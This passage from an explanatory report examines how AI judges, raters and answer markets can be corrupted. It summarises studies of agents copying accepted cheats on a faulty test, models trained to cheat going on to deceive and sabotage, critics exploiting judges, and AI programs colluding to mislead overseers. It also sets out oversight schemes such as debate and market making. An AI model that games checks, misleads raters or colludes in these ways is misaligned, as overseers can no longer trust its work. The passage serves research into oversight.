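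Still, harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. The audience could not penalise most falsehoods. The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so they could not know that one pitch for a watch case mentioned "silicone" when the product description did not. Real people had similar tastes to the simulated shoppers, preferring the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

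### How good are AI judges to begin with?

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive. On some questions, these judges are unreliable even before anyone trains a model to win their approval. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the test relies on the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. An AI model wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final test has 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

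The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and models made some of their mistakes by giving too much weight to how closely it answered that question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the two proposals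 swapped places.

A model would learn very little from a judge that guessed at random, but it can learn a judge's consistent bias. A model trained on these verdicts would probably learn to write proposals that echo the question. *TASTE* did not test this, since it trained no model on the verdicts.

A commenter on *TASTE* argued that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and could not search the web. The results partly support this objection, since Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at its highest setting.

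### When a judge's mistake becomes an example

AI systems can game automated graders too, and other systems can copy the trick. Import AI (2026) describes a study in which this happened among Google DeepMind's mathematics agents.

This copying needs no training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents (copies of language models that work through a task by themselves). Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Vaid never changed the models' parameters, so any change in behaviour came from what the agents read.

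When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could see their teammates' code and whether the tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, though, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission to cheat. Vaid told some agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of these 68 agents, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this. But rejecting a cheat did not make it harmless, because other agents could still learn from it how to pass. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

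In networks of 256 agents where each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. The cheating did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments are also an extreme case, since the grader rejected every honest solution.

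A wrongly accepted answer in an ordinary answer market costs the buyer one payment. If the answer is in a shared record, other answerers can also learn from it what the source accepts. If a developer later trains a model on the accepted work, the model is trained on the mistake too. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when Anthropic trained a model in settings where it learned to cheat, the model also began to show other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage.

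### What new ratings can and cannot fix

A developer can reduce over-optimisation by collecting new ratings as the model changes. In the example of the damp house, padded answers start at 2% of all answers, so a reward model has few chances to learn that raters dislike them. After mild training they make up 9%. If raters recognise the padding, their new ratings will lower its score before padded answers dominate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a related method that updates the reward model throughout training with information from inside the chatbot. But research reviewed in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* found that retraining the reward model on new human feedback only slows over-optimisation, and that each further round helps less.

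New ratings correct a reward model that has drifted from its raters, but they don't correct mistakes that the raters share. If Wen and colleagues had asked their raters to judge the trained model's answers and then trained it further on those judgments, they would have rewarded the most convincing wrong answers again.

Checking the answers deals with both problems, where it is possible. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were actually correct. A program had to pass the whole official set of tests, 34 on average, instead of the two easiest. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. The earlier results were therefore due to the reward, not the training method. But a check works only if it is correct, and in Vaid's experiments a single faulty test was enough to reward cheating.

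When nobody can check the answer, a developer can try to improve the judge. The researchers in *TASTE* first scored proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, other researchers agreed with their preferences 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only the judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements had arisen because somebody had misread a proposal. Agreement does not prove that the researchers were right, and no model had trained against these judges. Debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, is meant to give judges similar help with questions they could not settle alone.

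## Can a market for AI answers keep its judge reliable?

A market for AI answers can protect its judge against some of the four kinds of corruption, but none of the main proposals protects against all of them. Most pay someone to supply the evidence that an answerer left out, which makes it harder to win with a one-sided case. They don't help when the judge would still be wrong after seeing all the evidence, and they do little about bribery. Debate between AI systems has some experimental support, but the case for the market schemes is mostly theoretical.

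### Paying a possible liar

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes the simplest scheme. Suppose a house buyer wants to know whether a wall is damp, and a man she doesn't trust has plenty of evidence. She can check that each piece he shows her is genuine, but not whether he is hiding others, so he could probably make a convincing case either way.

Grace's solution is to pay the seller every time the buyer changes her mind within a fixed period. If she were about to end the period believing something that his full evidence contradicts, he could earn one more payment by showing her the rest. His most profitable plan therefore leaves her with the conclusion that his evidence as a whole supports.

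She may pay for that conclusion several times. Suppose she scores evidence in points, starting at −1, and a positive total means "damp". The man has a photograph of a stain (+2), a dry meter reading (−3) and a builder's report of damp (+3). If he shows her everything at once, her total moves to +1, so she changes her mind once and pays him once. If he shows her the pieces one at a time in that order, her total moves to +1, then −2, then +1, so she changes her mind three times and pays him three times.

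The buyer is the source here, and she can avoid paying by claiming that she hasn't changed her mind. Grace suggests that she commit in advance to acting on her stated belief, or to betting on it. That removes her reason to lie, as long as acting on a belief she no longer holds would hurt her more than paying. But the scheme assumes that she can recognise fake evidence and would reach the right answer if she saw all the evidence. If all the evidence would lead her to a wrong answer, the seller does best by persuading her of that answer.

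### Betting on what a judge would conclude

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers*, a 2014 essay that he reposted in 2020, proposes that two experts bet on what a judge would conclude if she heard them out. If one of them refuses to bet, she can treat the question as settled without spending any time on it.

If both experts are confident, their bets can pay for the judge's time. Suppose each expert thinks he has a two-thirds chance of convincing her, so each will risk $200 to win $100. The judge takes both bets. The loser pays her $200, she pays the winner $100, and she keeps $100 whatever she decides. If that is too little for the work, she raises the stakes until either the fee is large enough or the odds the experts will accept no longer leave her a profit.

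The scheme therefore gives the judge no reason to prefer one verdict over the other. The forensic psychologists who favoured the side that hired them also earned a flat fee, but here neither side hires the judge. Bribery is still a risk, because a verdict is always worth more to each expert than to her. Her fee is the difference between what an expert risks and what he could win, while a false verdict in his favour gains him the sum of the two. In the example, she earns $100, and winning instead of losing is worth $300 to each expert.

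Christiano's larger aim is to let a judge settle arguments that she could never follow in full. Either expert can challenge any claim the other makes along the way, and they bet on that challenge too. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can first give figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. An expert who lies about one country has to defend the lie for a smaller region, then a smaller one still, until the judge only has to count the trees on one hill. An expert who foresees this shouldn't bet much on a lie, so the judge rarely has to count any trees.

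The experts can bet minutes of the judge's attention instead of dollars. Each starts with a budget and can't make more claims once that budget runs out. To stop luck from deciding the argument, Christiano suggests that with *N* similar claims, no single bet should exceed about 1/√*N* of the total, or a tenth for 100 claims.

A commenter objected that the odds would depend on which expert was richer and could afford more risk. Christiano replied that this matters little if at least one of them is willing to risk as much as the judge's time is worth. The commenter also pointed out that on a question with more than two possible answers, both experts could cooperate to mislead the judge. Christiano accepted that the scheme works only if at least one expert argues for the truth, and said that it relies on some experts wanting to do so "because it is the truth". The bets don't give them that motive,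 since they pay for predicting the judge's conclusion even when she would be wrong.

### Training one model to move another's prediction

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) applies a similar idea to training AI. One model, the predictor, estimates what a human judge will conclude. Another, the trader, writes an argument meant to change that estimate as much as possible. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate, and the trader writes another argument. When the estimates stop changing, the judge considers all the arguments and gives a verdict.

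Training rewards the predictor for how close its estimate is to the judge's final verdict at every step, and the trader for how far each argument moves the predictor's next estimate. The developer then discards the trader and uses the predictor to answer questions. If the training worked, the predictor's answer is what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument.

The name comes from a comparison with a prediction market. Suppose a contract on the verdict "damp" costs 40 cents, and someone has an argument that would raise the chance of that verdict to 70%. Each dollar buys 2.5 contracts, which are worth $1.75 once the judge has heard the argument. If the argument would instead lower the chance to 10%, they can bet against "damp" at 60 cents and turn each dollar into $1.50. Any argument that moves the price is profitable, so a stable price suggests that nobody has such an argument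 left.

This makes one-sided answers harder to get away with, because whoever argues next can earn a reward by pointing out what an answer omitted. Ordinary RLHF doesn't reward anyone for doing that.

However, the trader must not plan ahead. A trader that did could earn more by releasing its evidence in an order that swings the estimate from 50% to 80%, then to 30%, then to 60%. Those swings total 110 percentage points, while releasing all the evidence at once would have moved the estimate by only ten. Christiano had similarly decided that Grace's scheme was unworkable because a liar who planned ahead could earn more by splitting his evidence into tiny pieces. Hubinger wants a *myopic* trader, which considers only the reward for its current argument. He thinks it should be easier to check whether a model plans across steps than how far ahead it plans.

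Hubinger would discourage lies by saving a copy of the trader with each argument. Later versions could question that copy or inspect its internal workings, then show the judge any deception they found. This would deter only the lies that later versions can detect.

### Does the prediction settle on the truth?

Hubinger's commenters doubted that training would reach the intended result. One gave an example in which a judge must estimate the sum of 100 numbers, which is really about 1,000. The trader presents two of the largest, 20 and 30, claims to have picked them at random, and argues that the total must be about 2,500. Hubinger replied that a later argument could expose the trick, so the trader would gain nothing from it in the long run. The commenter pointed out that this works only if the judge has room to hear all the arguments needed. Hubinger suggested that the trader could save space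 by citing the predictor's view that the earlier argument shouldn't convince the judge.

The same commenter thought the process might never settle. If the predictor gives the right answer from the start, arguments don't change that answer and the trader earns nothing. The trader could do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the judge has to estimate how many of many coins landed heads, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Every coin the trader reveals moves her estimate by half a head. If the trader reveals coins only some of the time, at random, the predictor can't know in advance which coins the judge will see. Its early estimates stay slightly wrong, and the trader keeps earning.

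Hubinger answered that a properly myopic trader would not do this, because it would treat the predictor's behaviour as fixed instead of trying to influence it. The commenter replied that nothing in the basic training method guarantees such a trader. Hubinger agreed that the developer would need extra safeguards, and that nobody yet knew whether they would work.

Another commenter imagined an opening argument that persuades the judge not to read anything else. No later argument could then correct the first, so debate would fail as well.

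Some questions take people a very long time to settle. One commenter asked what the predictor would do with a question as hard as "Is liberal democracy a good idea?" would have been for an educated person in 1690. Hubinger said the answer depended on unknown facts about neural networks, and guessed that just scaling up the methods available at the time of the exchange would produce a deceptive model. Hubinger also accepted that some false arguments might convince people even after they heard every counterargument. The scheme therefore blocks the search for a judge's mistakes only where another argument would correct them.

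### How does debate compare?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Hubinger thinks market making should reach better conclusions because the judge hears every potentially convincing position instead of two. But a debate judge has an easier job because she only has to pick the better of two arguments.

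The difference matters for long problems. Suppose the answer is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can check only one addition at a time. In a debate, one side gives a total for each half of the list, the other says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on that half, reaching a single number after ten rounds. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust the trader's total for half the list, so she would need to check about 1,000 additions.

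In response, Hubinger proposed letting the trader cite the predictor's totals for the two halves. If the predictor already handles shorter lists correctly, the judge can check the full total with one addition. The commenter objected that claims could then support each other in a circle. If the predictor wrongly believes that 2 + 5 = 8, the trader can use that to show that 8 − 5 = 2, and can use 8 − 5 = 2 to show that 2 + 5 = 8. A judge who can check each step but not the starting point would accept both.

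In a debate, the other side can point out a short circular argument. Hubinger replied that the judge could in theory insist that every claim rest on simpler ones. That is easy with lists of numbers, but for most questions it isn't clear which claims are simpler. The commenter conceded that the problem might be minor, because a true answer usually has many independent arguments behind it, which are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

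Debate has been easier to test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. When a single copy argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. Hearing an opponent evidently helped, although 58% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65%.

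AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In tests on code and logic, a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

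Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters to win, which makes their study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a better test of how a reward affects a judge. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a smaller Gemini model as the judge and keeping it fixed throughout training. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, it also saw a critique by the model that wrote the solution, acting as an opponent. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share in favour of the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

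Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, the familiar sign of over-optimisation. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also held up after the peak, which matters more than the higher peak because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

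But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, the judge favoured longer critiques, so critiques grew until the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit of at most 150, which also limited what an honest critic could explain. They think training with debate will probably lead to judge-hacking unless the designer restricts the players.

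The judge's accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether such a scheme rewards honesty. A judge who believes whatever an AI adviser argues will be right 90% of the time if the adviser happens to argue for the truth 90% of the time, but the adviser would be just as successful with lies. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one, a difference that is zero for this adviser.

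### Testing market making without training

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified form of market making with 16 language models. Each model played both the predictor and the trader. It answered a question, gave a probability, read an argument meant to change that probability, and answered again. The process stopped after ten answers, or once the last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of each other.

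The final answer was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. The Qwen models gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the test, and one gained 20 on questions about justice. The GPT models gained 1 to 3 points on four tests and lost 1 point on the fifth. OpenAI's two open-weight models each lost accuracy on four of the five tests. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

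The experiment provides little evidence about incentives. Nobody trained the trader to move the predictor, so it had no chance to learn which false arguments work. No human judge took part, and the predictor stated its own view instead of forecasting someone else's. Comparing the first and last answers can't separate the effect of market making from the effect of thinking for longer. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both players were acting in good faith, which is the assumption an answer market most needs to work without.

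### Letting the evidence settle the market

A market could also do without an overall verdict. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe a market in which people bet on an answer and submit evidence, and the evidence determines who wins. Their main example is a bet on which of several language models is best at some task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that gets the question right.

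The obvious way for a trader to cheat is to hold back questions that their favoured model would fail. To limit this, Hossain and colleagues settle the market by a weighted lottery. Once *K* questions have come in, a model that answers a share *θ* of them correctly wins with a probability proportional to *e*^(*θ*/*τ*). The designer chooses *τ*, and a larger value makes the result more random. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds *m* questions can change the probabilities by at most *m*/(*τK*) in total across all models.

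Suppose two models compete over 1,000 questions, one answering 90% correctly and the other 60%, and a trader holds 50 of the questions. With *τ* = 1, the trader can change either model's chance of winning by at most 2.5 percentage points by withholding questions, but the better model wins only 57% of the time. With *τ* = 0.1, the better model wins 95% of the time, but the limit on the trader's influence rises to 25 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that a client can ignore the lottery and look at the scores, which are informative as long as traders submit everything they have.

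The market pays people who submit evidence, even if they make no bet. It scores forecasts with a logarithmic rule and multiplies the result by a sum of money that shrinks as good evidence accumulates. For a given reduction in that sum, submitters earn the most when people are least certain of the outcome. If a submission reduces the sum from $100 to $90 when two outcomes are equally likely, the submitter earns $6.93. If one outcome is already 99% likely, the expected payment for the same reduction is 56 cents.

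Paying for evidence works only if something screens out worthless reports. In simulations for *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), paying an information supplier for each report filled the record with repeats, and the average number of wrongly settled contracts per simulated world rose from 0.80 to 2.22.

Hossain and colleagues rule out peer prediction for judging submissions because the people checking the evidence may have bets of their own. They would have a language model accept or reject each submission and give its reasons. Anyone who thought the decision was wrong could put up money and write a counterargument, and the same model would decide again. A successful challenger would get the money back with a small reward, and an unsuccessful one would lose it.

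The proofs cover withheld evidence but not fabricated evidence, and they assume evidence is free to collect. Everything else depends on the language model, which Hossain and colleagues call "a centralized point of failure". They expect better models to make fewer errors, but a trader can change the settlement directly by finding a false submission that the model accepts and keeps accepting after a challenge. The researchers haven't tested the market with real traders.

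### Buying information about information

A buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. One earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, gets around this by having an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it on the buyer's behalf. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that inspection alone can reward misleading answers.

Suppose the house buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the wall is damp. A seller shows her a photograph of a stain, which raises her estimate to 40%. The seller also knows that the stain may have come from a pipe that somebody has since repaired, which would lower it to 20%. She values information by how much it improves her expected logarithmic score. After seeing only the photograph, she expects it to have improved her score by

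0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31.

Someone who also knew about the pipe would put the chance of damp at 20%, and would value the photograph alone at

0.2 × ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.05.

| Information | What the person valuing it has seen | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph alone | Photograph | 0.31 |
| Photograph and pipe | Both | 0.04 |
| Photograph alone | Both | −0.05 |
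| Pipe, added to the photograph | Both | 0.09 |

The photograph alone leaves the buyer worse off than knowing nothing, but she would pay the most for it. A seller who also mentions the pipe gives up most of the price. The paper compares the gains when the wall turns out to be damp: 1.39 for the photograph alone and 0.69 for the photograph and the mention of the pipe together. These figures also show that the seller does better by hiding the pipe, but not that the photograph alone does harm.

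A market can remedy this with *recursive inspection*. Before the buyer's AI agent decides whether to buy the photograph, it can ask the market for information about the photograph, then for information about that information, up to a fixed depth. Someone can then earn money by selling the fact about the pipe.

The agent has to remember the information it buys while deciding what else to buy. In the paper's example, a person chooses between rice and legumes after learning that rice is unhealthy and raw legumes are toxic. Another seller explains that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this only to decide whether the warning about legumes is worth buying, and then forgets it, the person eats rice when they could have boiled the legumes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before knowing what sellers will offer, an ideally rational buyer can expect to do at least as well with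 recursive inspection as with any other method that uses only information the buyer has paid for.

For training AI, where producing information is expensive, they propose a *marginal-value reward*. Copies of one model take turns adding information until a copy expects to earn nothing by adding more. The judge then uses everything she has learned to assess how much each copy's contribution improved her decision, and rewards it accordingly. If the first copy showed only the photograph and another then mentioned the pipe, the first would earn −0.05 and the other 0.09. If the first copy expects this, it does better to mention both and earn 0.04. In equilibrium, the first copy gives the most valuable information that no later copy could profitably add to, and the others add nothing.

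This can fail when a true answer costs too much to defend. In another of the paper's examples, the judge initially prefers the worse of two options. Cheap information would lead her to the better one, which is worth 1 unit more to her. An equally cheap but misleading reply would change her mind back, and the information that refutes the reply costs 100. No copy will pay 100 to defend a gain of 1, so the misleading reply would go unanswered. The first copy foresees this and says nothing, and the judge makes the wrong choice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right answer, but they haven't yet.

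Both schemes make it harder to win by leaving out context, but they assume that the judge reasons perfectly from whatever she has seen. A real judge who gives too much weight to a confident tone would make the same mistake when she looked back to hand out the rewards, unless a later copy could talk her out of it.

### Bribes and newcomers

In most of these schemes the judge's pay doesn't depend on her verdict, but other people's pay does, so they still have a reason to bribe her. Market making is less exposed to bribery because the judge gives verdicts only during training, when nobody needs to have money on a particular answer. After that, the predictor answers without her, so a briber would have to corrupt many of her verdicts in advance or bribe the developer. That protection disappears if the developer keeps training the predictor on new verdicts about questions that people are betting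 on.

Opening a market to more people helps only if some of them want the truth to win or can profit from exposing a lie. In *Delegating to a mixed crowd*, Christiano imagines ten AI programs, of which one or two are helpful and the rest may be malicious. Each starts with a budget of points. Any program can propose an action and claim that the human in charge would approve of it, and any other can challenge the claim. They argue, the human decides, and the loser gives points to the winner. If the arguments work as intended, the helpful programs win points from malicious ones that try to interfere.

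Christiano warned that collusion becomes a serious concern if the programs' only goal is to earn points. The same concern applies from the start to an answer market that pays strangers. If each new account came with a budget, one person could also open 90 accounts and outnumber the helpful participants.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh try to prevent collusion by never fixing the number of copies in advance. If a group of copies agreed to mislead the judge, another copy could arrive and earn a reward for exposing them. But all the copies come from one model, so the next copy probably can't detect a mistake that the first one missed.

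## How can a designer foresee and limit the damage?

A designer can foresee much of the damage by working out, before launch, who would gain from a false verdict and what it would cost them to get one. Position caps, independent sources and random audits can then make corruption unprofitable, though they may mean smaller rewards, higher fees or slower payment. Hiding the stakes from a source can reduce a bias that the source hasn't noticed. But none of these measures helps a judge recognize a wrong answer that they can't understand, so for some questions the designer can do little except keep the stakes low.

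### A check before launch

1. Name the source and whatever it relies on. If a vote settles the bet, all the voters may be reading the same reporter.
2. List everyone who gains from each verdict, and how much. Include people outside the market, such as a company whose sales depend on the result.
3. Ask who can reach the source or its inputs. For a surveyor, that includes her family, her other clients and anyone who can get to the wall with a wet sponge.
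4. Estimate the cheapest way to change the verdict, counting any expected penalty. An attacker will look for the weakest point, so strong protection elsewhere doesn't help.
5. Pay people to fool the source, and count how often they succeed.

Polymarket's contract on the daily high temperature in Paris would have looked vulnerable by the fourth step. Whatever caused the suspicious readings there, a designer could have foreseen that warming one thermometer for a few minutes would cost very little, though it would carry a risk of arrest.

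The fifth step is informative only if the testers have good reason to try. If 60 testers all fail, the rule of thumb that applied to the surveyor's record gives 95% confidence that such testers succeed less than 5% of the time. But someone with $500,000 to gain can hire better people than a $100 prize would attract. To test an AI judge, a designer can train a model to win the judge's approval on questions with known answers, as Kenton and colleagues did in mathematics, and see when accuracy starts to fall. The judge may fail sooner on other kinds of questions.

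### A worked example

Suppose an attacker holds a position that pays $1,000,000 if a source reports damp and nothing otherwise. Corrupting the source would raise the chance of that report by 0.5, so the attacker would gain $500,000 on average. It would cost $20,000 plus a 10% chance of a $1,000,000 penalty, or $120,000 on average. The gain exceeds the cost, so corrupting the source is profitable under the corruption condition given earlier.

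The designer could instead settle the bet by the median of five independent sources. With only two possible reports, the median is the majority report, so the attacker has to corrupt three sources. This costs $360,000 and is still profitable. If the designer also caps each position at $600,000, the gain falls to $300,000, which is less than the cost of corrupting the sources.

| Design | Gain | Cost | Does corruption pay? |
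|---|---|---|---|
| One source, no cap | $500,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| One source, $600,000 cap | $300,000 | $120,000 | Yes |
| Five sources, no cap | $500,000 | $360,000 | Yes |
| Five sources, $600,000 cap | $300,000 | $360,000 | No |

With one source, the cap would have to be below $240,000. With five, anything below $720,000 is enough.

These figures assume that the attacker cares only about average profit, acts alone and can pay the penalty. Two partners with $600,000 positions would gain $600,000 between them, and corruption would be profitable again. An attacker with only $50,000 to lose faces an expected penalty of $5,000 per source instead of $100,000. The sources also have to be independent. If all five surveyors share a moisture meter, the attacker needs to corrupt only the meter.

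The example also favours the attacker by assuming that corrupting three sources raises the chance of a false verdict by 0.5, just as corrupting one did. If each bribe instead has an independent 50% chance of working, and every source that isn't corrupted reports a dry wall, the attacker has to bribe all five to get a 50% chance of a false majority. That costs $600,000, so the median would be enough without a cap.

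A designer will have to guess most of these numbers, so they should try several values. If the chance of a penalty is 5% instead of 10%, corrupting three sources costs $210,000, and even the design with both protections fails.

### Caps on what one person can win

The Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic prediction market operating since 1988, limits each trader to $500, as Vincent describes in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*. In the worked example, a $500 position would gain $250 from corruption, so the attacker would need 480 such positions to cover the cost of corrupting even one source.

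The Iowa markets forecast well despite low limits on stakes. According to Vincent, they beat the polls 74% of the time between 1988 and 2004. But their record is weak evidence that such limits prevent corruption, because their best-known contracts depend on national votes, which would be hard to falsify however much money was at stake.

A cap also limits informed traders. Vincent cites research from London Business School and Yale in which 3% of traders accounted for most of the process by which prices take in new information. If those traders rely on large positions to pay for their research, a cap gives them less reason to do the research. It also reduces what anyone can earn by correcting a false price.

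Caps do nothing if one person can open 90 accounts, so an exchange has to know who its traders are. From 29 January 2027, a new Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule will require US exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, according to Tupikova's *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026). That should make caps easier to enforce, but an attacker can still recruit friends or take another position on an exchange outside the CFTC's jurisdiction.

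### Several sources, or one drawn at random

When sources report numbers, taking the median also limits how far one bad report can move the result. Suppose five weather stations read 18.6, 18.7, 18.8, 18.9 and 19.0°C, and someone heats the coolest one until it reads 22.6°C. The average rises from 18.8 to 19.6°C, but the median rises only to 18.9°C. That smaller rise could still change the outcome of a bet whose threshold is close to the original median, such as 18.85°C.

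Making sources independent is harder than it looks. The reference price that settled Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract averaged prices from several large exchanges, yet Dai and colleagues found extensive manipulation. Traders buy Bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, so moving the price on one large exchange quickly moves it on the others. Five newspapers that all rely on one news agency have the same weakness.

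The designer can also name a pool of sources and draw one at random after betting closes. If the pool has 100 surveyors, bribing one of them in advance raises the attacker's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, which is worth $5,000 on a $1,000,000 position. The designer has to keep the chosen surveyor's name secret until the surveyor has reported, or the attacker can wait for the draw and bribe whoever is chosen.

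Both arrangements have drawbacks, because five surveyors charge five fees and a pool of 100 will include some who are worse than the one the designer would have picked. The designer should also avoid paying the sources for agreeing with one another, since that allows the attack in which a briber corrupts a majority without paying anything.

### Benchmarks that are expensive to move

The economists Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak studied how to build a benchmark, such as a reference price or interest rate, from data supplied by people whose profits depend on its level. In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2021), they show that if traders can secretly split large trades into small ones, the best unbiased weighted average weights each price by the amount traded.

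Suppose 100 people each trade $10,000 of an asset at a price of 100. A manipulator then makes 100 trades of $10 each at 102. If the benchmark counts every trade equally, it rises to 101, and the manipulator has spent only $1,000. If it weights trades by size, it rises only to 100.002. To move the weighted benchmark to 101, the manipulator would have to buy $1,000,000 of the asset at 102, and would lose about $20,000 if the asset is really worth 100. That loss protects the benchmark only if the manipulator would gain less than $20,000 from raising it.

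The main US replacement for LIBOR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, also relies on real transactions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates it as the volume-weighted median rate on overnight loans backed by US government debt. A bank can no longer move the rate by skewing an estimate. The drawback is that the new rate measures the cost of secured borrowing, while LIBOR was meant to show what banks paid to borrow without security.

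A designer can also make manipulation more expensive by settling contracts only against benchmarks measured during busy hours. Dai and colleagues found that 56% of the five-minute periods they classed as manipulated fell overnight, compared with 40% of normal periods, and that 44% fell at weekends, compared with 27%. Trading volume is lower at those times, so a trade of a given size moves the price further.

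Averaging over time protected the Bitcoin contract well. After Polymarket began using a 60-second average, the remaining last-second pushes no longer overturned results more often than in normal periods, and Dai and colleagues found no sign that manipulators responded by spreading their trades across the minute. Averaging would also work for temperature bets. A false jump of 5°C that lasts 12 minutes can settle a bet on the day's highest reading, but it raises an hourly average by only 1°C. The drawback is that people who want to bet on the peak temperature would have to bet on something slightly different, the highest hourly average.

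### Random audits

An auditor repeats a source's work to check its verdict. Auditing every settlement would cost as much as having a second source, but auditing some at random can deter corruption in all of them, because an attacker can't predict which ones the auditor will choose.

In the worked example with one source and no cap, suppose an audit always exposes corruption and leads to the $1,000,000 penalty. The existing 10% chance of detection still applies. If audits happen after the winners are paid, the designer has to check at least 43% of settlements to make corruption unprofitable. If they happen before payment, checking 28% is enough, because an audit that finds corruption also cancels the attacker's gain, but every winner waits longer to be paid.

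These shares are high because the position is large relative to the penalty. They would be even higher if the attacker couldn't pay the penalty, so a designer might hold back part of each trader's winnings for a few months. The Gujarat trial supports audits only as part of a package of measures.

An audit also needs something more reliable than the original verdict to check it against. A second surveyor can open up the wall to see what is there, but a second reader of an essay can only offer another opinion, and a disagreement between two readers doesn't prove that either was corrupt.

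### Hiding the stakes from the source

A source that doesn't know which answer will be rewarded can't favour it, even unconsciously. The forensic psychologists who scored the same offenders differently all knew which side they were working for. The law professor Christopher Robertson proposed in *Blind Expertise* (2010) that an intermediary should choose the expert and pass on the file without revealing which side wants the opinion.

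A litigant could still consult several experts and show the court only the opinion it liked. If each expert has a 30% chance of favouring the litigant, asking five gives an 83% chance of at least one favourable opinion. The court therefore needs to know how many experts the litigant consulted.

It is hard to hide the stakes from a source when the bets are public. Emanuel Fabian wrote his report on the missile near Beit Shemesh without thinking of any bet, but bettors soon contacted him. Hiding the stakes can also leave a source unprepared. If the Institute for the Study of War had known which road intersection a bet depended on, it could have checked any edit there especially carefully.

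A designer can sometimes hide the important case among ordinary ones. For example, a surveyor might inspect 20 walls without knowing which one has a bet on it. That costs 20 fees instead of one, and she may inspect each wall less carefully than one she knew mattered.

### Giving manipulable data less weight

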